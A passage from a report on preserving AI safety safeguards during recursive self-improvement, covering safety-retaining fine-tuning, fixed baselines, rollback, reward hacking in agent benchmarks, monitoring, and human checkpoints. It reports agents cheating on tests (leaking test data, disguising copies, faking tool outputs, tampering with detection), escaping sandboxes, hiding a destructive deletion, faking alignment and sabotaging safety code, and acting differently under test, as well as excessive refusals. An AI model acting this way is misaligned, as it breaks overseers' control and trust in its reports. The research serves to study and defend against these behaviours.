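The methods differ more when the training data is poisoned. With 30% harmful data, DER's attack success rate was still only 4.8%. The rate for Learning without Forgetting, which stores no safety examples, rose to 55.6% with 20% harmful data. Its good result at 10% is suspect because its attack success rates there match those on benign data to the decimal in all three tasks that Alssum and colleagues tried. However, DER makes the model refuse too many harmless requests. After the poisoned mathematics training, it refused 14.4% of harmless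 requests that looked suspicious, compared with 1.3% for ordinary fine-tuning.

A self-improving pipeline would put a model through many stages of fine-tuning. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two models on three tasks in succession: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. Without protection, the final attack success rate depended largely on which task came last, so a test on a single task can mislead.

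Replay can teach a model new safety behaviour or preserve the behaviour it already had. Training Mistral-7B on written refusals and helpful answers lowered its attack success rate by 51.1 percentage points compared with the original model, but raised its refusal rate on a set of difficult harmless requests by 53.4 points. Training it to reproduce the original model's output scores changed these rates by only 5.4 and 5.1 points. The 51.1-point drop means the original model must have answered more than half of the harmful requests, so copying its behaviour preserved that weakness.

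Their results are also a warning for methods that work on a model's internals, because a developer who checked only the "refusal direction", a pattern of activity associated with refusing, would have misjudged both Mistral and Llama-3-8B. Training Mistral on written refusals made it safer than copying the output scores did, even though it rotated this direction further. Llama-3-8B kept most of its refusals when the researchers removed the direction after training on written refusals.

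*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) combines several of these ideas while adapting models to medicine, law and code in turn. It estimates which directions in the trainable weights matter most for safety, removes most of each update's component along them, and adds safety training when refusals fall too far. Llama-2-7B-Chat started with a safety score of 91.4, an average of its scores for refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias. Ordinary fine-tuning cut this to 43.6, while SafeAnchor kept it at 85.2. On the new domains, SafeAnchor scored 61.4, compared with 62.7 for ordinary fine-tuning.

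Another approach is to leave out the training examples that do the most damage. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, drop those that would change the weights most, which requires no safety data. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) suggests a limit to such filtering. After full fine-tuning on the 100 harmless examples that conflicted least with safety, the attack success rate still exceeded 52%. That filter was based on the direction of updates, not their size, so the result doesn't directly test the first method.

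### Safety data in pretraining

When a developer pretrains a new model from scratch in a round, there are no old weights to anchor, but the developer can still reuse safety data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters and added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well when the stakes are high, which made up about 1% of the training text.

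The researchers then gave the models dilemmas with two possible actions. In one, a model designing its successor chooses between instilling the developers' goals and its own. The added documents reduced the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on questions for which the researchers had written matching documents, and from 40% to 6% on the other questions. Removing text about AI from the training data reduced the share on the first group of questions only to 31%.

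The difference persisted after post-training. Given a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the added documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without them. Adding the documents only in the final 1% of pretraining worked almost as well as including them throughout (15.2% against 13.2% after post-training), so a developer could apply the method to an existing base model. Average capability scores fell by two to four points.

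*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well safety built in during pretraining withstands later fine-tuning. The study used SafeLM-1.7B, a model whose makers had rewritten unsafe web pages as safe explanations and refusals before pretraining. After one pass of training on mathematics, the average success rate of attacks on SafeLM rose from 0.16% to 0.80%. For an ordinary model with the same safety post-training, the rate rose from 2.58% to 14.16%. However, SafeLM was much weaker at general tasks.

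Shang and colleagues used SafeLM as a teacher for more capable models. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. A student of the same size kept its general ability and reached only 5.16% after the mathematics training. Training on answers written by the teacher did not give this protection (15.47%). The larger Llama-3-8B benefited less, reaching 11.86% compared with 16.66% for ordinary safety training. When 20% or more of the later fine-tuning data was harmful, the same-sized student lost its advantage over ordinary safety training. A pipeline could keep one small teacher unchanged and use it for every new model, though Shang and colleagues did not test repeated use.

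### Fresh safety training after each round

A developer can also let capability training weaken a model's safeguards, then repair them before promoting the model. This requires examples that address the current model's weaknesses. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) automated the process. Their system writes attack prompts for the current model, pairs better and worse answers from its responses, and trains on both safety and helpfulness. They report a 12.41% improvement in safety for small models, with as little as an eleventh of the data that human-supervised methods used. However, other models grade the answers, so their errors become part of the training.

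Repeated safety training can also make a model needlessly cautious. To limit this, Yu and colleagues confined safety updates to one refusal circuit. With supervised training, Llama-3-8B then had an attack success rate of 5.66% on HarmBench, compared with 16.98% for ordinary LoRA training, and it refused 1.6% of harmless prompts instead of 18.8%. In repeated runs, updating the same number of randomly chosen neurons worked less well, so the choice of circuit mattered. On Qwen-2.5-7B, however, ordinary training had the lower attack success rate, at 0.63% compared with 6.92% for the confined version.

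SafeAnchor repairs a model only if its refusal rate falls below 95% of the original model's. It then trains the model for 200 steps on safety and domain data, and extends the training once if that isn't enough. Repair was needed after 3 of 15 domain adaptations. The first 100 steps recovered 1.9 points and the next 100 recovered another 0.8, while doubling the total to 400 added only 0.2.

### Why the baseline must stay fixed

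Whether a model needs repair depends on which earlier model it is compared with. Suppose a pipeline promotes a new model if its refusal rate on harmful requests is no more than two percentage points below its predecessor's. The original model refuses 98% of these requests, and each round lowers the rate by exactly two points.

| Round | Refusal rate | Compared with previous model | Compared with original model |
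|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | −2, passes | −2, passes |
| 2 | 94% | −2, passes | −4, stops |
| 3 | 92% | −2, passes | – |
| 10 | 78% | −2, passes | – |

The first rule allows a two-point drop from the previous round, so it passes all ten rounds while the model's refusal rate falls from 98% to 78%. After n rounds, it permits a rate as low as (98 − 2n)%. If the two points are instead measured from the original 98%, the rate may never fall below 96%, so the second round fails at 94%.

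Random error makes the first rule even worse. With 520 test requests, the difference between two models that refuse 98% and 96% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, if their results are independent. A reviewer who sees only one round could reasonably attribute a two-point fall to chance, but a 20-point fall from the original is too large to explain that way.

The training objective can also contain a moving baseline that is easy to miss. Guo and colleagues use the original model's refusal rate to trigger repairs, but another part of their method, SafeAnchor, penalises differences from the previous model, so small permitted changes can add up. The circuit penalty and DER's stored scores both use the original model as the baseline. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead used each updated model as the next teacher, and their models moved progressively further from the original.

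*SAHOO* (2026), a framework for recursive self-improvement, proposes a stricter comparison. It estimates the probability that a cycle's quality is more than a set margin below the best quality of any earlier cycle. This standard rises as the system improves and never falls, but one lucky measurement can set it too high.

The developer should keep the reference model as well as its scores. A pipeline that repeatedly selects models on the same test will eventually overfit to that test, and the developer can run the reference model on a new test only if it has been stored. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a gate that rejects any change supported only by old tests. The self-improving system cannot edit the gate's criteria. In one small experiment, accuracy rose from 20% to 70% under this gate, which also rejected a candidate that had become less accurate.

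Even a stored reference can change by accident. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (2026) reports that an automatic file migration replaced the model weights used in two test conditions partway through a run. Its remedy is to record which model produced each response and exclude runs where the record is missing or has changed.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that a net gain can hide failures on cases the previous version solved, and recommends carrying old test cases forward to each generation. For refusals, this means comparing results request by request. A model's refusal rate could stay at 96% even if it stopped refusing one dangerous kind of request and started refusing another kind more often. A fixed baseline also preserves the flaws of the original, as the Mistral experiment showed, so a pipeline needs an absolute minimum.

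### Returning to an earlier saved model

Going back to a saved model restores its weights exactly, which retraining cannot guarantee. To do this, the developer needs a stored copy of each promoted model and a way to tell which one was still sound. In the example above, a developer who discovered the problem after round ten and went back only one round would get a model that refuses 80%.

The rule for stopping the process also needs to be sensitive to small losses. *SAHOO* halts the process when a cycle preserves none of its constraints, which detects a complete failure but would miss constraints being lost gradually.

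Restoring the earlier weights does not undo every effect of a bad round. The rejected model may have written training data, and if traits can pass through unrelated text, its successor could acquire them from that data. The developer therefore has to know which model wrote which data, and discard the affected data. In robotics, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* notes that a software rollback cannot restore behaviour that depended on a gripper someone has since replaced.

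Smaller changes are easier to reverse. The loop in *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* starts with the change that needs the fewest resources and is easiest to reverse, and moves to the next only when measurements show that the first is insufficient. It edits the model's weights only if doing so scores better than both a new prompt and a removable LoRA adapter on the same tests.

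### Dispositions other than refusal

A method that preserves refusals may let other dispositions drift. This applies most directly to circuit anchors, which constrain less than 2% of the features and deliberately leave the rest free to change. Liu and colleagues define the circuit by its effect on refusals, prove a bound only for refusals, and test only whether the model refuses harmful and harmless requests.

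Liu and colleagues present this narrowness as a strength, because it leaves capability training undisturbed, but that doesn't answer the objection. Their procedure could in principle find circuits for other behaviours if a developer could specify the output to look for. Specifying the output is easy for a refusal, which usually begins in a recognisable way, and much harder for a misleading report on an experiment.

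SafeAnchor's results suggest the concern is realistic. The final safety score was 93.2% of the original, even though the repair mechanism allows refusals to fall by only 5%. If refusals stayed within that limit, truthfulness or bias, which the mechanism doesn't monitor, must have worsened by more than 5%. Bach and colleagues do track truthfulness and commonsense reasoning as well as refusals.

Replay is a partial answer, because it can protect any behaviour that the stored examples contain. Alssum and colleagues stored requests that were harmful or looked harmful, but a developer could also store examples of honest reporting.

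Tice and colleagues ran the broadest tests, using dilemmas that cover deception, power-seeking and deliberately poor performance on evaluations. The tests measure which action a model selects in a short multiple-choice question, which is weaker evidence than how it acts during a long task. The added documents also did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.

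### How many rounds the tests covered

| Method | What the developer needs | Longest test |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit anchors | The original model and transcoders for it | One run of 5,000 steps |
| Replay of stored safety data | A few hundred examples, with the original model's output scores for DER | Three tasks in sequence |
| SafeAnchor | Safety examples and a separate refusal test | Three domains in sequence |
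| Safety data in pretraining | Control of pretraining, or a suitable teacher | Post-training, then one fine-tuning |
| Safety updates confined to a circuit | A refusal circuit extracted beforehand | One course of safety training |

Circuit anchors have had the longest test by number of updates, at 5,000 steps, but the objective never changed. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that the latest task had a large influence on safety, so a method that works throughout a long run with one objective could still fail when the next round introduces a new one. None of these methods has yet been tested over ten promotions with new data and a new objective each time, which would be much closer to a real pipeline.

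## How automated scoring fails inside the loop

Most methods for preserving safeguards depend on measurement. SafeAnchor starts a repair only when a test shows that refusals have fallen, and a release gate can reject only the models that score badly. Capability training does too, because reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer. People cannot read everything that models write, so an automated loop needs a substitute for human judgement, such as a test suite, a reward model or a language model acting as judge.

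An automated score matches human judgement only in part, and training pushes a model towards whatever raises the score. Reward hacking means scoring well on a test or reward without doing what its designer wanted to measure. It becomes easier when the system has access to the scoring process. An agent that can edit the scoring code can raise its score directly, but even one that can only submit work and read the results can learn, over many attempts, what earns high marks.

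### Four ways a score can mislead

A flawed test gives high marks to work that doesn't do the intended task. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an April 2026 Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an example. Their agents had to train a model to recognise correct solutions to mathematics problems, and noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was often right. That pattern let them score well without the supervision method they were supposed to be studying.

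Even a well-designed test can leak, and its score then measures the system's access to the answers more than its ability. NIST, the US standards institute, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task with information it would not have in the real situation.

A judge can also share the model's errors, most likely when the two are the same model or closely related. Suppose a model gets 10 of every 100 answers wrong, and its judge can recognise only five of those errors. Training removes the five the judge penalises and rewards the five it accepts. The measured error rate falls to zero, but the true rate falls only to 5%, and more rounds with the same judge will not lower it further. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, includes evidence that model judges favour their own outputs. It also warns that using models to evaluate models adds uncertainty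 unless someone checks the results against human judgement or the task itself.

Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose one version of a model behaves well everywhere, and another behaves well only under test. Both get the same safety score, so if the second is more capable, an automatic loop will promote it. A fixed baseline doesn't solve this, because a new model that refuses 98% of harmful requests, as the original did, may have kept the safeguard or may have become better at telling a test from ordinary use.

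Researchers compare how a model behaves when it has reason to think someone is monitoring it with how it behaves when it does not. Ulurmak and Kurban caution that the results depend heavily on the exact conditions and scoring. Reading the model's written reasoning helps only sometimes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. A model could presumably also recognise a test without mentioning it.

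### Agents that train models and build other agents

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), used in section 1 as a measure of progress, also provides some of the best evidence on cheating. Each agent received a small base model, a target benchmark and ten hours on one graphics processor. It could use any method except training on the test questions, changing the scoring code or handing in a different model. A language model then audited each run, and any run it flagged received only the untrained model's score.

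In the later and larger set of runs, the auditor raised 23 flags across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs. Most often, agents loaded the benchmark's questions as training data. Some placed test questions among supposedly synthetic examples, and in one case Opus 4.6 tried to disguise the copies. Opus 4.6 also wrote training data to match specific failures on one test, and used a public dataset that contained material derived from another test. After repeated failures, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official instruction-tuned model instead of its own.

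Some of these cases may have been mistakes. One benchmark's test questions are labeled "train" in a public dataset, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to notice what they were. Human engineers also study a model's errors before collecting more data, so whether this counts as cheating is partly a matter of degree.

Opus 4.6 had both the highest score (23.2%) and the most flags, so Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score (21.6%) and no flags.

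*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write a program that uses a given language model to solve problems in mathematics, science or software. The agents could test drafts on a development set, but the final score came from problems they had never seen. A separate container held all the answers, and the answer key for the final test arrived only after the agent had finished.

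An auditing model flagged five of the 117 runs (39 combinations of model and task, three runs each), but cheating did not raise the final score in any of them. In three flagged runs by GPT-5.3-Codex, the final score was lower than in either of its other two runs on the same task. In mathematics, the flagged run scored 1.7%, while the other two scored 25% and 38.3%. Only five of the 39 combinations beat the human-built baseline on average, though the models tested were from early 2026 or before.

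Agents cheated much more often when they had no legitimate way to complete the task. To validate the auditor, Lu and colleagues ran eight trials in which the agent's program had no valid access to the language model it needed. Seven ended in clear violations, and the auditor's verdict matched a human's in all eight. At AISI, a configuration mistake made a cybersecurity task impossible to solve, and the model kept trying until it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. In PostTrainBench, one agent acknowledged a ban on using a paid model to write training data, then broke it about four and a half hours later, after several failed training runs. The ban had probably dropped out of its context by then.

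A long-running loop will sometimes give its agents tasks they cannot complete without cheating. A low rate of cheating on solvable tasks is weak evidence of how the agents will behave on tasks they cannot solve honestly.

### Cheating rates in current models

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker covers newer models and measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. The table combines rates from Gray Swan and from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

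| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Every model AISI tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. Cheating rates among Google's models alone range from 8% to almost 63%, so a developer's name is a poor guide to how often a particular model cheats. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for GPT-5.4 as 14.1%. AISI found no clear relation between capability and cheating in its own tests, and thinks the details of training matter a great deal. It regards its figures as lower bounds because its automatic monitor may miss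 cases.

Telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating but does not eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. When not warned against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so an automatic loop would have overestimated their ability by more than half. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more when warned.

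Even a cheating rate below 1% can matter in a loop that keeps only the highest-scoring results. Suppose agents propose 1,000 changes, eight of which involve cheating, and the loop keeps the ten with the highest scores. If all eight are among those ten, they make up 80% of what the loop keeps.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

The study by Wen and colleagues, the April experiment described in section 1, is the clearest case of agents making progress on a research problem while also exploiting its test. The agents had to train a strong model using only labels from a weak one, which resembles the position of people who supervise a system more capable than themselves. Their score was the performance gap recovered:

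PGR = (trained student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels were right 80% of the time, a student with a PGR of 0.23 would be right 64.6% of the time, and one with a PGR of 0.97 would be right 79.4% of the time.

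The two researchers reached their 0.23 by tuning four existing methods for seven days. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 reached the 0.97 after working in parallel for five days and sharing code and findings, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents could start from the researchers' baselines and submit as many attempts as they liked, so the comparison is better evidence of what cheap, fast iteration can do than of who has better ideas.

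The agents raised their scores in several ways that none of the researchers had predicted. They had no access to the correct labels but worked some out from the scores they received. In one extreme case, an agent trained many models that differed only in their random seed, kept the one that did best on the test and used it to train the next generation. Submission limits suppressed such behaviour only when very strict, at around ten attempts in hundreds of hours.

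Selecting on luck in this way can look like steady progress. Take 100 equally good models that each answer 70% of questions correctly, and test each on 1,000 questions. The standard error of one score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 100 scores will on average be about 2.5 standard errors too high, which makes that model appear about 3.6 points better than the others.

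Wen and colleagues could tell how much of the gain was real only because they had held back other tests. The best method worked on two datasets the agents had not used in their search, with a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, according to Import AI (2026). A second method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they had not drawn out the larger model's knowledge well enough, but note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular datasets and models.

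People therefore did much more than pick a topic. They chose a problem with a measurable answer, removed patterns that agents could exploit, and decided which results to distrust. They used the chat dataset for the search because the other two datasets were easier to hack. The agents made it easier to propose and try ideas, which made good evaluations more valuable. Wen and colleagues conclude that designing evaluations is becoming the bottleneck in alignment research.

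A later Anthropic experiment was closer to production. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix alignment failures in an early saved version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The winning method needed just over 2,000 training examples. People had again chosen the benchmarks. In the wider project, agents worked on ten kinds of alignment failure in smaller models, and their methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen. Anthropic did not test whether the gains last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, as they would need to in a loop.

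Opus 4.8 monitored about 1,600 transcripts from that project and found attempts to cheat in 39, or 2.4%. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most attempts, because this model's misbehaviour still tends to appear in its written reasoning. But the monitor and the models it checked are all Claude models, so they could share blind spots. AISI's results give another reason for doubt, because the earlier Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the specific action that counted as cheating.

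### How cheating in training can spread

When a model cheats during reinforcement learning and is rewarded for it, training makes cheating more likely. The effect may spread beyond the task. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which tested this in coding environments from the company's own training. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on tasks where those cheats worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing coding tasks. For example, it pretended to share its developers' aims and sabotaged code for safety research.

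This is a form of emergent misalignment. One explanation is that if a model has learned that its developers would object to a behaviour, and training rewards that behaviour anyway, the model may become more inclined to act against their wishes in general. Standard safety training on chat-like requests made the model behave well in similar conversations, but some of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. A developer who tested only conversations could therefore have missed the problem and promoted the model.

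Three measures reduced the problem. Preventing the cheating removed the source of the problem, and more varied safety training helped the model behave well in more situations. The third measure was telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared, presumably because cheating no longer meant defying anyone. This third measure limits the damage from a flawed test but doesn't fix the test, so the scores remain unreliable. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 that also found cheating learned in training led to more serious misbehaviour.

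Cheating can also spread between agents without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and more than 20,000 agents. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. The rate was 94% among those who saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the cheat only partly helped, since 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer turned it down. Agents also kept cheating when they moved to a new problem with an empty record. There, 70% of those who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had earlier seen an empty record.

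Agents that share code and findings, as Anthropic's did, could pass on cheats in the same way. As with an agent's notes, deleting the shared record would not fix a model that had already trained on it.

### Keeping the test out of the system's reach

These failures support the design rule that a system being improved should not be able to change its own test. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a review on a personal blog, gives the example of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The agent raised its score on a standard software benchmark from 20% to 50%, but its logs show that it also faked tool outputs and tampered with the markers used to detect this. The gain is credible because the researchers kept the final verification outside the loop.

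Separation requires more than blocking changes. The Meta-Agent Challenge also kept its agents from reading the answers and gave them no feedback from the final test. Such feedback can reveal the answers, as in Anthropic's April study, where agents learned hidden labels from scores alone. A developer can let agents use one test freely during development and reserve another for the promotion decision, ideally running it only once per candidate. The test environment also has to contain the agents. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

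Developers tend to add rules against cheating one incident at a time. *BAITBENCH* (2026) observes that several of PostTrainBench's rules look like patches for behaviour seen in early trials. Human inspectors and model judges can both miss cheating, so Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, plants shortcuts in the tasks and has a program reliably detect when an agent uses them. This gives a dependable count for the planted shortcuts, though an agent could still find one that nobody planted.

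Separation does not prevent a test from becoming too easy. A test is saturated when the best models score so close together that it can no longer rank them. If two models score 98% and 99% on 200 questions, the difference is two questions. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29. According to Anthropic, models went from scoring in the low single digits on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, to saturating it in two years. They saturated CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research, in fifteen months. A loop that keeps optimising against a saturated test selects mostly on noise and the test's remaining flaws.

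The system being improved could write harder questions, but a person would have to decide which ones count toward its score. Otherwise, the system would be setting its own standard again.

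## Where people can hold a decision

A developer can reserve several decisions for people, including which test questions count. An approval button alone is not enough, because the pipeline may carry on while the request waits, or the person who receives it may have no power to refuse.

### The parts of a checkpoint

A checkpoint for promoting a new model sits between the final evaluation and the script that puts the model into use. Its trigger determines which cases reach a person, such as every promotion or only those where a safety score has moved by more than a set margin. The reviewer needs a specific question that can be answered no, such as "Has this model kept the safeguards of the fixed baseline?", because a vague one like "Any objections?" is easy to leave unanswered. The pipeline supplies the evidence for answering it, such as test results for the new model and the reference model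 side by side. A named person must have the authority to refuse, and the pipeline must have a default action if nobody answers.

If a pipeline continues by default when a reviewer doesn't reply, the approval step only notifies them. This default matters most when the loop is fast. Suppose a request arrives at 6 p.m. on Friday and the reviewer opens it at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later. If each round takes six hours, the pipeline will have finished ten rounds by then, enough for the refusal rate to fall from 98% to 78% in the earlier example.

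A trigger usually works better when it is tied to a kind of action than to a date. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines a "review gate" this way, as a human decision required for a class of actions. It also lists eight questions that a record should answer: why the system acted, which source, model, memory, permission and tool it used, who approved the action, and what changed. Many approval logs hold only a name and a time, but a developer who had all eight answers for every promotion could trace a bad decision back to its evidence.

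Authority is the part of a checkpoint that companies can most easily leave vague. *Conservative Meta-Agent Search* (2026), a paper on automated trading agents that redesign themselves, recommends that the people who set the objective and the risk limits be different from those who build the system proposing changes. It also recommends giving a reviewer independent of both groups the power to promote and to halt. The paper did not test these roles, but it did test an automatic gate, which kept the existing system in 42% of decisions. The paper treats that figure as valuable partly because sign-off easily becomes a formality when nearly every candidate passes. In 1.2% of decisions, the gate still let through a change that made the system worse on its full objective, so a gate of this kind also needs a way to undo changes.

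An emergency stop lets people interrupt work in progress, while a checkpoint holds work until someone agrees to it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI trains models in an environment with no internet connection and automatically stops the job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, a person can also order a stop, and the model's output ends within 35 seconds. A pipeline needs both stops and checkpoints, because people who approve work in advance can't foresee every problem.

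### Eight places to stop, and what remains reversible

A developer could put a checkpoint at any stage of the round. The later it comes, the more evidence the reviewer has and, in general, the less they can undo.

| Place | What a person decides | What remains reversible afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Research goal | Which problem agents work on, with how much computing | Nearly everything except the computing spent and what people have learned |
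| Training data | Which data enters the run, and which models wrote it | Everything until training starts; after that, only a return to an earlier saved model removes its effect |
| Change to the training process | Whether a new objective, method or piece of training code goes into use | The code, immediately; the models trained with it, only by retraining or discarding them |
| Change to the tests | Whether a new test replaces or joins the old one | The test, if the developer kept the old version; decisions based on the new one need a second look |
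| Large training run | Whether to start, continue or stop | The weights, which the developer can delete; not the computing, or anything the model did outside its sandbox |
| Promotion | Whether the new model helps to build the next | The choice of model; its data, code and findings only if someone can trace them |
| Internal use | Which staff and agents may use it, with what access | Access; not leaked information, stolen weights or damage to outside systems |
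| Release | Whether customers get access or the public gets the weights | Hosted access; not published weights |

Choosing the research goal is the decision OpenAI most wants to keep for people. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* quotes the company as saying "a key long-term role for people will be deciding what is worth doing". A checkpoint here takes little work and stops a project before it has any effect. It is also weak, because nobody yet knows how the agents will pursue the goal. A person can approve "improve performance on long coding tasks" without being able to know that the winning method will weaken the model's refusals.

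OpenAI's September report divides AI research into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The first phase covers what to continue as well as what to begin, so people have to reconsider their approval of a goal as results arrive. A project that began as a way to make training cheaper may involve rewriting the reward model three weeks later.

Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that which model wrote the training data matters more than whether the data looks harmless. A reviewer can refuse data without reading it if the model that wrote it later failed a safety test.

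A seemingly small change to the training process can affect every later model. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, one model lost far more of its safety when it was trained to imitate correct solutions from self-play than when it was trained with reinforcement learning. A reviewer who checks only that the data is harmless would miss such a difference. The reviewer needs trial runs of both methods, compared on safety tests as well as capability scores.

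Changes to the tests should have a separate checkpoint because they alter the evidence used at every later one. If a loop replaces a hard refusal test with an easier one, the next model may appear safer without having changed. Running both tests on the stored reference model shows whether the new test is easier. If the reference model refuses 98% of the old requests and 99.5% of the new ones, a new model's 99% on the new test is no improvement. The developer can restore the old test at any time, but must then recheck each promotion that relied on the replacement.

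A large training run lasts long enough for people to make several decisions during it. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because new abilities emerge at each level and make such arguments hard to complete.

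OpenAI had already had to stop runs in progress. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the container service it used for training and later restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On 7 August, it placed further restrictions on its Astra model alone, after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by another 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of that reduction.

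OpenAI's researchers had found other uses for the machines. That is a good outcome if the concern is what one dangerous model might do. But a checkpoint meant to slow the whole loop would have achieved very little, because slowing the loop would require a checkpoint that covers the pool of computing power and not just one model.

Promotion is probably the best single place for a checkpoint. The candidate is finished, so people can test it, and if the sandbox contained it, it has not yet influenced anything else. Soon after promotion, it may be writing training data and repairing the code for its successor. A developer can decide on internal use by staff separately and in steps, for example by letting a model read code before letting it change any.

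The checkpoint at release is the most visible, but it comes too late to govern the self-improvement loop. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices meant to manage them. Proposals still concentrate on release. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), for example, calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. This would protect the public from a dangerous product, but it would not stop a company from using the same model internally for months to train the next one.

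### A structure that outsiders can freeze

James Ginns, Lydia Preston and Malcolm Murray set out the most complete design for checkpoints inside the loop in a December 2026 paper for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They summarise it in *How to govern self-improving AI* (2026). They start from the rules for nuclear power, aviation and finance, which assume that people can understand the work, that it moves at a pace they can follow, and that someone can answer for it. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) undermines all three assumptions. They see no agreement on a moratorium in sight, so they ask how people could stay in control if the loop begins to close.

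Their structure puts the AI model that does the research in a sandbox whose only exit is a gateway made of ordinary software, not an AI model. The gateway records each action, allows only the kinds of operation people have approved beforehand, and can stop everything at once. Because the gateway itself carries out the action, the model cannot propose one thing and run another, and it cannot ignore an order to halt.

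Before a project begins, human researchers sort the actions they expect into risk tiers. Routine work then goes ahead at full speed, while anything harder to reverse needs a written case that people must approve. Ginns and colleagues give the examples of changing the training process that will produce the next model and changing the evaluations used to judge it.

Two AI monitors watch the research model. The first comes from the model's own developer and checks every action before the gateway carries it out, because only a model of similar ability could keep up. But it may share the research model's blind spots or collude with it, so a second monitor, from a different AI company, has to approve every non-routine action and checks samples of the routine ones. The second monitor answers to an independent external panel, which reports to a government body and can bypass the developer's board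 to do so.

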